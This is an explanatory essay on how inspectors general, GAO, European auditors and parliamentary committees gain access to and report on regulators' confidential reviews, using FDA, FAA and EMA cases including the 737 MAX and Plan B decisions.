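# Audits of regulators that review in confidence, from drugs and aircraft to AI evaluation

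## Confidential reviews and the bodies that audit regulators

In a confidential review, a regulator assesses a product using material that the public may not see in full. Much safety regulation works this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses trial results and manufacturing data supplied by the manufacturer to decide whether a medicine may go on sale. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft using the builder's design documents, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union using files much like the FDA's. Outsiders can rarely check for themselves whether these agencies decide well, so they depend on audit bodies. These are public bodies that have a right to examine a regulator's work and are separate from the office that did the review: inspectors general, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), courts of auditors,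 ombudsmen and parliamentary committees.

### Why the files stay closed

Regulators usually review in confidence for commercial reasons. Applications contain trade secrets and confidential commercial information that would help a rival, and US law protects both from release. Staff may also keep their doubts out of a draft memo if they expect it to appear in a newspaper. For this reason, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, exempts much internal deliberation. Security is another reason when a file could help an attacker, for example by describing the weak points of an airliner's systems or the results of confidential tests of what an AI model can do.

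The commercial reason for confidentiality extends even to rejected drugs. When the FDA rejects an application, it sends the company a complete response letter (CRL) listing the deficiencies. The agency traditionally published these letters only if the drug later won approval, according to RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of them in the name of "radical transparency", but it posts documents online for approved drugs, so the vast majority were already on its website, as Wicks and Butler (2025) point out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*. The agency usually said nothing about drugs that never won approval, and its regulations treat even the existence of an application as confidential.

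The public instead had only the sponsor's own announcement, if there was one. FDA staff, who can read the letters, have compared them with what sponsors disclosed. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 letters in which the agency had declined to begin a review. The letters gave 644 reasons, of which 544 were scientific deficiencies. Applicants had disclosed 16 of the letters and 35 of the reasons. A 2015 FDA analysis, cited in HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters*, found that sponsors left 85% of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns out of their public disclosures. The FDA has some interest in showing that companies' disclosures are incomplete. But these are simple counts, and nobody outside the agency had the full set of letters needed to make them.

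In September 2025 the FDA also began to publish letters on pending and withdrawn applications, and promised to release new ones promptly. In April 2026 an unnamed company petitioned against the policy, arguing that the letters gave away competitively sensitive information and that sponsors should at least get notice and ten days to object (BioSpace, *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*). The FDA suspended the releases that month, then published 14 more letters in July (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused*). By November it appeared to have paused again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, has also criticized the policy. She told an industry convention that publishing certain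 letters is "just not legal" under the FDA's own regulations, though she said in the same session that it drives FDA staff "crazy" when a press release does not match the letter (BioSpace, *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*).

The FAA has kept most of its file on the Boeing 737 MAX confidential. It grounded the aircraft after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and let it fly again in November 2020 after Boeing modified it. FlyersRights, a passengers' group, requested the documents behind that decision under FOIA. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them. Tatel (2023), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration*, upheld the agency. Boeing had argued that even a table of contents could give competitors a "roadmap" to its methods, the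 same word the drug company used in its petition. Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen", and the head of the FAA had told a House committee that transparency was one key to restoring trust, but Tatel held that neither had explicitly committed to releasing these documents.

The ruling also covered some of the FAA's own comments on Boeing's submissions, because they would have revealed Boeing's data. The agency withheld two sets of these comments entirely. Losing the comments matters more for accountability than losing the design documents. The public can learn what the FAA concluded from its summary of the review and the published directive on the aircraft, but the comments could show what its engineers questioned during the review.

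Commercial secrecy is a reason to keep a file from competitors, and therefore from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from someone legally bound not to pass it on. This reasoning applies less well to the argument that confidentiality keeps reviewers candid, since a reviewer may be as guarded with an auditor as with a journalist.

### The audit bodies and whom they answer to

In the United States, the auditor closest to a regulator such as the FDA or FAA is the inspector general of its parent department, who has statutory access to the department's records. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services audits the FDA, and the inspector general of the Department of Transportation audits the FAA. Each reports to both the head of the department and Congress. GAO is Congress's own auditor, outside the executive branch, and much of its work begins with a request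 from a committee or an instruction in a statute.

Courts of auditors are GAO's closest European counterparts. The European Court of Auditors, which is not a judicial body, examines how EU bodies spend money and whether they get results. It reports to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The European Ombudsman, whom the Parliament elects, investigates maladministration in EU bodies, including the EMA, in response to complaints or on the office's own initiative. The Ombudsman can recommend a remedy but cannot order one. Parliamentary committees answer to their chamber and ultimately to voters, which gives them more political weight than any auditor has but also more reason to want a particular finding.

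All of these bodies audit the regulator, not the company. An inspector general, for example, audits the FDA by asking whether what an FDA inspector found at a company's factory reached the people deciding on the drug. The inspector general works mainly from the administrative file, the agency's own record of reviews, memoranda and minutes, and need not repeat the laboratory work. But the file contains only what the company chose to send and what the agency found out for itself, so an auditor who reads nothing else may miss whatever the company left out.

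### What it means to hold a regulator to account

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, neither access to a file nor its publication is enough for accountability. Openness helps by giving a forum information, but no particular forum has to examine what an agency publishes or reach a verdict on it.

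Scholars have argued over whether the last element belongs in the definition, since reporting and debate might be enough. Bovens kept it because the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely providing information. But he preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get results even though they cannot formally punish anyone. Someone else can also impose the consequences. An ombudsman or audit office typically exposes a failing and suggests an improvement, then leaves it to parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency. The auditor has little power of its own over the agency and relies on the power of the body it reports to. Bovens called this "diagonal" accountability.

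Forums also differ in what they examine. Bovens noted a distinction in the literature between accountability for procedure and accountability for the product, and the same distinction applies to audits of regulators. A process audit examines whether a decision followed the regulator's rules and usual practice, while a merits review examines whether it was right on the technical evidence.

A decision can pass a process audit and fail a merits review, as pilot training for the 737 MAX shows. The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down. Boeing assured the FAA that MCAS could activate only in one unusual manoeuvre, a high-speed, wind-up turn, and that pilots therefore needed no special training in it. The agency agreed to leave the system out of its report on pilot training. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with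 prosecutors that Tatel quotes, that one of its employees had realised that MCAS also triggered at the speeds of a standard commercial flight. Tatel did not have to decide whether the FAA had followed its procedures. If it had, an auditor would find a request, a technical reason for it and an approval, and the decision would pass a process audit. It would fail a merits review because the technical reason was false. But reviewers who looked only at the FAA's file might have missed this, because Boeing kept the employee's discovery from the agency.

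Process audits are easier because an auditor can compare a file with a rulebook without being a pharmacologist or a flight-control engineer. The auditor also avoids the charge of second-guessing the experts. The weakness is that the agency often wrote the rulebook. The political scientist Rachel Potter has argued that agencies set procedural rules to their own advantage. Magazinnik's lecture slides for MIT students, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, contrast this argument with older theories of congressional control. Another weakness, according to Bovens, is that too much emphasis on administrative integrity can produce a proceduralism that makes an agency worse at its job.

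### Patrols and alarms

Someone has to decide which files an auditor opens. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave political science its standard vocabulary for this choice. In Magazinnik's summary, "police patrol" oversight means that Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings. "Fire alarm" oversight means that Congress enables citizens and interest groups to watch the agencies on its behalf, chiefly by giving them access to information, standing to sue and help in organising. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms because patrols are expensive and mostly turn up things that no voter cares about, whereas responding to an alarm earns a constituent's gratitude. They concluded, optimistically, that Congress controls the bureaucracy rather well even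 when it seems to be paying no attention.

The alarm system is poorly suited to confidential review because it depends on outsiders who can get information. FlyersRights, the kind of group the theory relies on, sued for the FAA's papers and lost. When the file is closed, the agency's staff and the company are best placed to raise an alarm because they have already read it. If they don't, a problem may come to light only through an accident.

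Even where outsiders can see the evidence, their alarms are not necessarily credible, because the people who raise them are by definition affected by the decision, as Bawn (1994) observed in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*. She was commenting on a model by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins in which a legislature can believe an informant who has given something up to speak, who would suffer for lying, or who is known to want what the legislature wants. A company with a rejected drug may meet none of these conditions, and the FDA's counts of what sponsors leave out are a reason for caution about the company's version of events. An auditor with access to the file can check such a complaint against the record. Audit bodies are therefore useful to a legislature that relies mainly on alarms, even if they conduct no patrols of their own. In practice, inspectors general and GAO do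 both kinds of work, some of it planned and some in response to a complaint or scandal.

### Four questions to ask of an audit

Bovens's definition requires the actor to inform the forum, so one test of any audit of a confidential review is whether the auditor sees the agency's whole record. An agency that chooses which documents to hand over also determines much of the audit's verdict. The MCAS case shows that even the agency's whole record may not be enough if the company holds the document that matters.

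The forum has to question the actor and pass judgement, so the auditor needs enough expertise to judge what it sees. An auditor that can follow the procedure but not the science will produce a process audit whatever its mandate allows, and it will have trouble telling a bad decision from a defensible one that some of the staff disliked.

Secrecy raises the question of whether the auditor can report what it found, which does not arise in the ordinary case. A diagonal forum such as an auditor gets its force by reporting to others, usually parliament and, through it, the public. If the law that closes the file to outsiders also bars the auditor from describing its contents, legislators may have to trust the auditor's finding, much as they previously trusted the regulator's decision.

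Bovens required only that consequences be possible, but an auditor who cannot enforce a recommendation depends on what the agency, the minister and the legislature do with it. He also offered three standards for judging the result: whether elected representatives gain more control over the agency, whether the agency finds it harder to abuse its power, and whether it learns to do its work better. These standards can conflict. An agency that responds to a critical audit by adding a form for reviewers to sign has arguably done something to meet the first two, but may have learned nothing about how to judge a drug.

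## What auditors may see and what they may publish

US law gives auditors very wide access to a regulator's files but holds them to the same secrecy as the regulator. An inspector general who reads a company's trade secret in an FDA file may not publish it, and neither may the FDA's reviewer. But auditors can still give a committee of Congress much of what they must keep from the public. Some limits of these powers became clear only when an agency refused to hand over information.

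### Inspectors general

Section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code gives an inspector general the right to see all records, reviews, documents, recommendations and other materials available to the department that relate to the programmes the inspector general oversees. This right applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless Congress has passed a statute that expressly mentions the inspector general and limits that access. An agency therefore cannot refuse access by citing a law that merely orders it to keep something secret.

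Congress added those words in 2016, after the Justice Department had read the older version narrowly. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave inspectors general access to "all" records but did not specify whether this applied when another statute forbade disclosure. Such statutes protect wiretap, grand jury and consumer credit information. The department's inspector general wanted this information, and other parts of the department disputed his right to it. The deputy attorney general put the question to the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch.

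The Office of Legal Counsel's *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015) concluded that officials could share the material in most cases, but not when the inspector general's review had little or no connection with enforcing criminal law or, for the credit information, with counterintelligence. The office reasoned that a general right of access does not override a specific, carefully drawn restriction unless Congress clearly indicates that it should. It found no such indication in the 1978 Act, and it read the Act's history as showing that Congress expected inspectors general to respect other secrecy laws.

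The department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, objected at once. His office argued in *DOJ OIG Releases Statement Regarding OLC's July 23, 2015 Opinion* that the ruling undermined its independence, and Horowitz (2015) made the complaint to the Senate in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*. The council of inspectors general, CIGIE (2015), wrote to Congress that the opinion "sharply curtails" his authority. Other inspectors general also had reason to worry, because the opinion interpreted an access clause they all relied on, and federal law contains many specific secrecy provisions, including those that protect drug and aircraft files.

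Congress first addressed the problem with a provision in the Justice Department's spending law for 2016. *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, accepted that the department had to disregard the three restrictions for the rest of that fiscal year. The Inspector General Empowerment Act then permanently changed the access clause, so that a secrecy law that does not mention inspectors general can no longer block their access, as the 2015 opinion had said it might. Most inspectors general still need the attorney general's approval to see grand jury material, but the Justice Department's own inspector general, whose office had started the dispute, does not.

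The clause is weak on enforcement. Under the U.S. Code, when an agency unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general must report the matter to the head of the department, who may be responsible for the refusal. Inspectors general can also tell Congress, but they may not subpoena a federal agency. They may subpoena anyone else, and a court can enforce the subpoena. An inspector general could therefore demand a manufacturer's internal messages, including the kind that would have shown what Boeing's employee knew about MCAS, but would first need some reason to look for them.

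### GAO and the suit against the Vice President

Unlike inspectors general, GAO has an express right to sue a federal agency for records. 31 U.S.C. 716, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, sets out the procedure. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can send the agency head a written request. The agency has 20 days to respond and must describe what it is withholding and why. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to the President, the White House budget office, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress, and may sue after another 20 days.

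The law rules out a suit in three situations. The first is when the President has designated the activity as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and the second is when a statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to the Comptroller General. The third is when the President or the budget director certifies that FOIA would allow the agency to withhold the record as internal deliberation or law enforcement material, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. Whichever official certifies this must sign the certificate personally and explain it in full.

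FOIA's exemption for trade secrets is not a ground for that certificate. The President can therefore stop GAO from suing for a reviewer's candid memo but cannot use the same power to protect a company's manufacturing data. This means the executive branch can most easily withhold from GAO the record of what the staff argued about, which is the part of the administrative file most useful to an auditor.

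GAO has less power over companies than an inspector general does. It may subpoena a private party only for records that a law or agreement already entitles it to see. If a manufacturer never sent a document to its regulator, GAO probably cannot force the manufacturer to produce it unless a statute or contract gives GAO access.

GAO first used its right to sue in February 2002, 22 years after Congress granted that right. Two Democratic congressmen had asked GAO to investigate a task force on energy policy chaired by Vice President Dick Cheney, and GAO wanted to know whom the task force had met and how it chose them. GAO gave up its request for minutes and notes. The Vice President's office supplied some records of costs and, later, the names of six staff members, but maintained that GAO had no authority to investigate. GAO then followed each step in the statute, and neither the President nor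 the budget director issued a certificate.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia nonetheless dismissed the case, *Walker v. Cheney*, in December 2002 without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. The judge held that the Comptroller General had not suffered the personal, concrete injury that the Constitution requires of a plaintiff. The judge also stressed that neither chamber of Congress nor any committee had issued a subpoena for the information or authorised the suit, and noted that the four senators who had written in support had not signed as committee chairmen.

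GAO (2003) thought the decision was wrong but decided not to appeal, because an appeal would have taken years and private litigants were already seeking much of the same material. It disputed the point about the senators, arguing that two committee chairs and two subcommittee chairs had confirmed in a later letter that they had acted for their committees. It also complained that private citizens now had more power than the Comptroller General to enforce a right to government information. GAO maintained that its audit rights were intact because the court had not ruled on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* warned, however, that the decision could significantly limit GAO's leverage over the executive branch.

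In 2017 Congress amended the statute to confirm that GAO may obtain records "through the bringing of civil actions" and told courts to recognise that authority. The amendment might not prevent another dismissal, because the judge in *Walker* based the dismissal on the Constitution, which a statute cannot change. A committee's subpoena or its formal approval of the suit would probably help GAO more.

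Agencies have reason to know that GAO rarely sues. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee, accused the White House budget office of refusing to cooperate with at least 14 GAO audits, at least ten of them required by statute. Federal News Network's *Trump administration faces bipartisan pushback as lawmakers vet a slew of nominees* (2026) reported that Joni Ernst, a Republican senator, also called the office very slow to respond. The nominee for deputy director of the office replied that GAO has seven times as many staff as the office and had 50 inquiries open with it in mid-2025. The budget office is also one of the two authorities that can block GAO's access to a record by issuing a certification.

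### Trade secrets and Congress

Section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it an offence to reveal trade secrets acquired under the FDA's main regulatory powers, including those in drug files. It permits disclosure within the Department of Health and Human Services and to a court hearing a case under the Act. It does not authorise anyone to withhold information from either House of Congress, or from a committee or subcommittee acting within its jurisdiction. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for any federal employee, including those at the FAA, to disclose business secrets without legal authority.

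The department's inspector general can read the drug file either as an officer of the department or under the 2016 access clause. GAO's position is less clear, because section 301(j) does not list it among the permitted recipients. GAO can argue that it works for Congress and that the section never mentions withholding records from the Comptroller General. An agency could reply that Congress settles such questions explicitly when it wants to. The U.S. Code's *Access to Certain Information* provides that nothing in the Social Security Act limits GAO's access, but it includes no such provision for the drug law. A request from a committee, which can demand the trade secrets itself, avoids most of this argument.

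GAO must keep a record as confidential as the agency that supplied it must, and its staff face the same penalties for leaking it. An inspector general's right of access likewise does not include a right to publish what another law protects. But under the U.S. Code, GAO's duty of confidentiality does not authorize it to withhold information from Congress, so a committee can receive details that GAO has to leave out of its public report.

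Committees can also demand documents themselves. The Supreme Court has long treated investigation as part of the power to legislate, and a committee can back its requests with a subpoena. Anyone who defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has generally declined to charge officials who withheld material because the President claimed executive privilege. A committee can also go to court, which is slow, or apply political pressure. Neither helps much when an agency does not answer requests, as happened with many of those the Senate sent the FAA after the 737 MAX crashes.

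Members of Congress have much more freedom than auditors to publish what they learn. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects them from being sued or prosecuted for what they do as legislators. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected a senator who had read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its record. It did not cover his arrangement with a private publisher to print them. Later cases also excluded press releases and some public distribution of committee reports.

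A committee could therefore put a company's trade secret in its hearing record, and the company would have no claim against the members, though their own chamber could still discipline them. The risk of disclosure may make an agency less willing to give a file to a committee than to GAO, even though it has weaker legal grounds for refusing the committee.

### The European powers

Article 287 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union entitles the European Court of Auditors to any document or information necessary for its task, and lets it audit on the premises of EU bodies that manage revenue or spending, including the EMA. Another article lets it sue in the EU's Court of Justice to protect its prerogatives, so it avoids the difficulty GAO had in *Walker*. But because its remit is financial, it can examine whether the EMA assesses medicines efficiently and on time, but would find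 it harder to justify reading a file to decide whether a particular medicine deserved approval.

The European Ombudsman examines individual decisions more closely. EU bodies must give the Ombudsman the information requested for an inquiry and access to the file. They could refuse on properly substantiated grounds of secrecy until 2008, when the Parliament removed that exception from the Ombudsman's statute. The Ombudsman's staff may inspect confidential documents, but the complainant may not. Officials and members of EU institutions have a treaty duty of professional secrecy that expressly covers information about businesses. If an agency refuses to cooperate, the Ombudsman can tell the Parliament but cannot fine the agency or seize its papers.

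The Parliament's own committees of inquiry are weaker than either, and much weaker than committees of Congress. Article 226 of the same treaty lets the Parliament set up a temporary committee to investigate alleged breaches of EU law or maladministration, unless the facts are before a court. Under rules agreed in 1995, EU institutions and national governments can withhold documents on grounds of secrecy or security under national or EU law. The committee can ask an institution to send an official, but the institution chooses whom to send. The committee has no subpoena power and cannot punish a witness who lies or stays away. The Parliament proposed stronger powers in 2012, but they needed the consent of the Council and the Commission, and the proposal stalled.

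### Clearing a report for release

An auditor who has read a confidential file must write a report that the law allows others to read. In the United States, auditors usually go over the facts with the agency first, so that an error does not discredit the findings. They then send the agency a draft and invite written comments. The agency can dispute findings at this stage but cannot veto them. The law generally limits GAO's comment period to 30 days, unless the agency shows that it needs longer. GAO normally prints the agency's letter in the final report and answers the points it does not accept.

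The agency's lawyers or security staff also review the draft and mark passages that contain trade secrets, personal data, security details or other protected information. They may consult the company that the information belongs to. Auditors can challenge these markings. They can also remove a detail and keep the finding, for instance by calling a product "Drug A" or by giving a total for a group of files. Otherwise they delete or black out the passage. US government auditing standards require a report to disclose that information was omitted and to explain why.

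If a public report would have to omit too much, the auditors can write a restricted version for readers who are entitled to the details and a public version for everyone else. The U.S. Congress requires a similar arrangement by law for audits of defence and other government contractors. An inspector general lists the significant findings in an annex to the regular report to Congress and notes each redaction. Named committees must receive the unredacted annex within seven days. A committee's chair or senior opposition member can also demand the full audit, which the agency must deliver within 14 days.

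GAO produced two versions of its 2016 audit of the FDA's computer security. The agency's systems hold the confidential data that companies submit. In the public version, GAO reported that the FDA had not always protected its network boundaries, limited users to the access their jobs required or encrypted sensitive data. It made 15 recommendations to improve the agency's security programme. In a separate report with limited distribution, it recommended 166 specific actions to fix individual weaknesses.

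Readers of the public version therefore learned that the FDA had a serious problem, what kind of problem it was and how many repairs GAO wanted, but not where an intruder could get in. The split worked because GAO could state its conclusion without the technical details. An audit of a scientific judgement is harder to divide this way. If an auditor concludes that a reviewer was wrong to dismiss a safety signal in an unpublished trial, the public may need to see some of the trial data to understand the criticism, let alone judge it.

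Another weakness of sensitivity review is that the audited agency marks which passages are sensitive in a report that criticises it. The agency may sincerely think a passage sensitive and also find it embarrassing, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason led it to mark the passage. A committee that receives the unredacted version can compare it with the published one, which is a real check if someone on the committee's staff takes the time.

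The U.S. Code requires an inspector general's office to post any document recommending corrective action on its website within three days of sending it to the head of the department, leaving out anything the law protects from disclosure. The twice-yearly summaries to Congress take longer to publish. FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office* reported in 2026 that the inspector general for Homeland Security had been unable to post the last two. Lapses in funding had disrupted the office, and the department's secretary also had to approve the summaries before they could go to Congress.

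### The removals of January 2025

These powers are of little use if auditors are afraid to use them. A US president may remove an inspector general but must follow a procedure, which Congress tightened in 2022. In his first term, President Trump had dismissed several inspectors general with little explanation beyond a loss of confidence. Law & Crime reported that the amended Act requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive rationale with "detailed and case-specific reasons".

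On 24 January 2025, Trump removed 17 inspectors general without giving that notice. They included those of the FDA's and the FAA's parent departments. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*, each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and only two cabinet departments kept their inspectors general. The White House called those dismissed "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" in a statement quoted by Government Executive (2025).

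Eight of them sued, including the inspector general for Health and Human Services. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that the President had violated the Act but refused to reinstate them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). An injunction requires irreparable harm, and she held that losing 30 days in office did not qualify. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* explains that even if she had reinstated them, the President could have sent Congress the notice giving his reasons and removed them again a month later.

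Reyes put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Townhall's *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings* (2026), an article on a conservative site, reports that by July 2026 the Court had ruled that a president may remove the heads of independent agencies at will. It also calls the ruling narrow. The decision does not necessarily settle the inspectors general's case, because the Act never restricted the grounds on which a president could dismiss them. It only required the president to give Congress notice and an explanation. The Clearinghouse still listed the inspectors general's case as ongoing in July 2026.

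Inspector general offices have shrunk and are issuing fewer reports. The average office in a cabinet department had lost 19% of its staff since the end of 2024, according to a Partnership for Public Service study covered in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). By June the President had fired nearly 20 inspectors general, and in 2025 his administration had put a hold on funding for their council (Newhouse, 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*). In September 2026, GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* reported that the Education Department had filled its inspector general's post temporarily for longer than the law allows.

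The new appointees may also be closer to the administration. T. March Bell, the inspector general whose office now audits the FDA, sent letters to state anti-fraud units threatening to cut their federal funding. In them he blamed earlier leaders of the health department and promised that "under President Trump and Vice President Vance's leadership, that ends today". A former chair of the inspectors general's council argued in The Daily Beast's *Trump Is Turning Government Watchdogs Into MAGA Lapdogs* that Bell had identified his office with the administration he is supposed to oversee, and that an official who helps carry out a policy cannot later judge it impartially. This is an opinion piece about Medicaid fraud and is not evidence that Bell's office has gone easy on the FDA. But a critical audit from his office would now be more persuasive than a favourable one, because readers would have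 less reason to suspect that loyalty to the administration had influenced it.

GAO escaped the removals because it is part of the legislative branch, but it has had only an acting head since Gene Dodaro retired in December 2025. The White House has nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the budget office that Peters accused of stonewalling GAO. Congress normally sends the President a list of candidates first, but FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee* reported that this did not appear to have happened. If the Senate confirms him, Ueland will decide whether GAO sues his former office.

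## Two audits that compared FDA decisions with their peers

Few auditors can tell whether a drug trial was large enough or its statistical method was sound, even with a legal right to read the whole file. They can instead collect decisions of the same kind, work out how the agency usually handles them, and look for any it handled differently. This takes good access and some patience, but auditors don't have to evaluate the drug themselves.

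In 2005, GAO compared the FDA's disputed refusal to allow over-the-counter sales of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, with 11 years of comparable decisions. In 2025, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed a sample of 24 drugs that the FDA had approved on early evidence, to see whether the problems with one notorious approval had occurred in others.

### The refusal of Plan B

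Plan B consists of two pills of levonorgestrel, a hormone used in many birth control pills. It can cut the risk of pregnancy by up to 89% if a woman takes the first pill within 72 hours of unprotected sex, and it works best when she takes it early. The FDA approved it for prescription use only in 1999. In April 2003 the sponsor, Women's Capital Corporation, applied to sell it over the counter. The FDA had already accepted that the drug was safe and effective under a doctor's care. To approve a switch from prescription to over-the-counter sale, the agency mainly has to decide whether people can use the drug properly on their own.

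According to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2005), two offices in the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (the drug centre) normally review the first switch application for a new class of drug. One specialises in over-the-counter medicines and the other in the relevant field of medicine. If their directors agree, they sign the decision letter to the company. If they disagree, the director of the Office of New Drugs, one level up, decides. The head of the drug centre can overrule them all but rarely takes part.

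The two directors and the director of the Office of New Drugs agreed that Plan B should be sold without a prescription. In December 2003 two advisory committees of outside experts had jointly voted 23 to 4 for the switch. But on 6 May 2004 the centre's acting director, Steven Galson, refused it in a signed letter. He pointed out that the sponsor's main study of how women used the pill had 585 participants, of whom only 29 were aged 14 to 16 and none were under 14. He thought the data did not show that young adolescents could use the drug safely without medical supervision.

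Nineteen senators and 29 representatives, none of them Republican, asked GAO to find out how this had happened. GAO examined how the FDA had reached the decision, how the decision compared with earlier ones, and whether other contraceptives carried age limits. It did not judge the science, which would have looked like taking sides in a political dispute about teenage sex.

GAO read the FDA's package of documents on the decision, the minutes of internal meetings, the staff's written reviews and some internal e-mails. It interviewed the reviewers, their directors, Galson and the acting deputy commissioner for operations, as well as members of the advisory committees and officials of the two companies that had owned the drug. It also spoke to medical societies and to campaigners on both sides. It based its description of normal practice on the FDA's procedure manuals and what officials told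 it, and it checked the FDA's list of past switch decisions against the records of the trade association for over-the-counter medicines. When the people it interviewed disagreed and no document settled the matter, it reported every account.

GAO's record was incomplete. FDA officials told GAO that no documentation was available for some internal communications, and GAO could not establish whether these had concerned Plan B. Meeting attendees had confirmed the minutes written by review staff, but nobody had confirmed those written by the commissioner's office. Mark McClellan, the commissioner until March 2004, and his deputy, Lester Crawford, gave no interviews. McClellan commented that the decision came after he had left and that he had dealt with staff in his usual way. Crawford's lawyer wrote that Crawford had played no part in the review and had later agreed with Galson without reading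 the staff's reviews.

### One letter in 94

From 1994 through 2004 the FDA decided 68 applications to switch drugs from prescription to over-the-counter sale, including the one for Plan B, and sent 94 letters about them. The head of the drug centre signed only one, the letter refusing Plan B. Advisory committees considered 23 of the applications, and Plan B's was the only one the FDA turned down after a committee recommended approval.

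Refusals were fairly common. Fourteen of the 68 applications received a letter like Plan B's, and eight of those 14 later won approval. It was rare for the FDA to refuse an application that both the committee and the officials who would normally sign supported. GAO did not state how many of the 23 applications the committees had endorsed, so it is not possible to calculate how often the FDA rejects favourable advice. The agency had departed from a committee's advice on one other occasion, when it approved the painkiller Aleve in 1994, which a committee had opposed, but only after the sponsor had changed its application to meet the objections.

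An auditor who compares enough features of almost any decision will find something unique about it. The signature still matters, because it shows that everyone who would ordinarily have decided the matter disagreed with the result. A more serious weakness is that none of the other 67 applications was for a contraceptive, a difference that might have justified different treatment. GAO partly addressed this by looking at contraceptives already on the market. None had an age limit for safety reasons, whether on prescription or over the counter, and the FDA had not required studies in children for any of them.

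GAO also called Galson's reasoning novel, though it did not call it wrong. He argued that younger adolescents have less control over their impulses, that easy access to the pill might lead some of them to have riskier sex, and that data on older teenagers could not settle the question. The reviewers replied that the FDA had long applied findings from older patients to adolescents and had never asked whether cognitive maturity would change how they used an over-the-counter drug. Galson acknowledged to GAO that no earlier switch decision had used this rationale.

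The evidence was less one-sided than the votes suggest. Reviewers noted that 82% of participants aged 16 or under (18 of 22) had taken the second pill on time, compared with 78% of older participants (36 of 46). One FDA reviewer who was otherwise favourable thought the sample was too small to assess risky behaviour. But the committee had voted 27 to 1 that the study's results held for the general population, including adolescents, and staff had found five further studies of women who received the pills in advance. GAO reported the figures but did not assess how much the evidence proved about 14-year-olds, which a merits review would have had to decide.

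### When the FDA decided

John Jenkins, the director of the Office of New Drugs, and his deputy, Sandra Kweder, told GAO that they had learned soon after the committee's vote in December 2003 that the application would fail. They said they heard this from Galson and Janet Woodcock, the acting deputy commissioner for operations, and understood that the direction came from the commissioner's office. Galson and Woodcock denied saying it.

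The documents did not settle the dispute. According to the minutes of a meeting on 15 January 2004, Galson told the reviewers that a refusal was "recommended". Reviewers at the meeting, who did not finish their reviews until April, wrote that he had told them the decision would be a refusal. Galson told GAO that he had been "90 percent sure" in January but had made up his mind only in the last few weeks, after reading the whole file. On 2 May, four days before he signed, he e-mailed the agency's head of paediatric therapeutics for help with wording on adolescents' cognitive development.

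An official who is still assembling his reasons that late may have settled on the answer first, or he may have been writing up a view he had held for months. GAO reported that the accounts conflicted, and it did not choose between them.

### The FDA's objections

FDA officials had to read the draft report in a room with a GAO representative instead of receiving the usual copy. They could not copy any of it or make telephone calls, and they wrote their comments from notes and memory. Woodcock, whose account was among those in conflict, signed the covering letter.

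In its comments, the FDA disputed the finding that senior managers had been unusually involved. It argued that the head of the drug centre is responsible for all the centre's decisions and regularly takes part in controversial cases. GAO agreed that managers are more likely to step in when a decision is prominent, but maintained that their involvement was unusual for a switch. The FDA's examples were the approvals of thalidomide for leprosy in 1998 and the abortion drug mifepristone in 2000, which were both decisions about prescription drugs, not switches. The centre's director did overrule reviewers on thalidomide. There was no disagreement over mifepristone, and the commissioner signed the letter to protect the identities of the staff.

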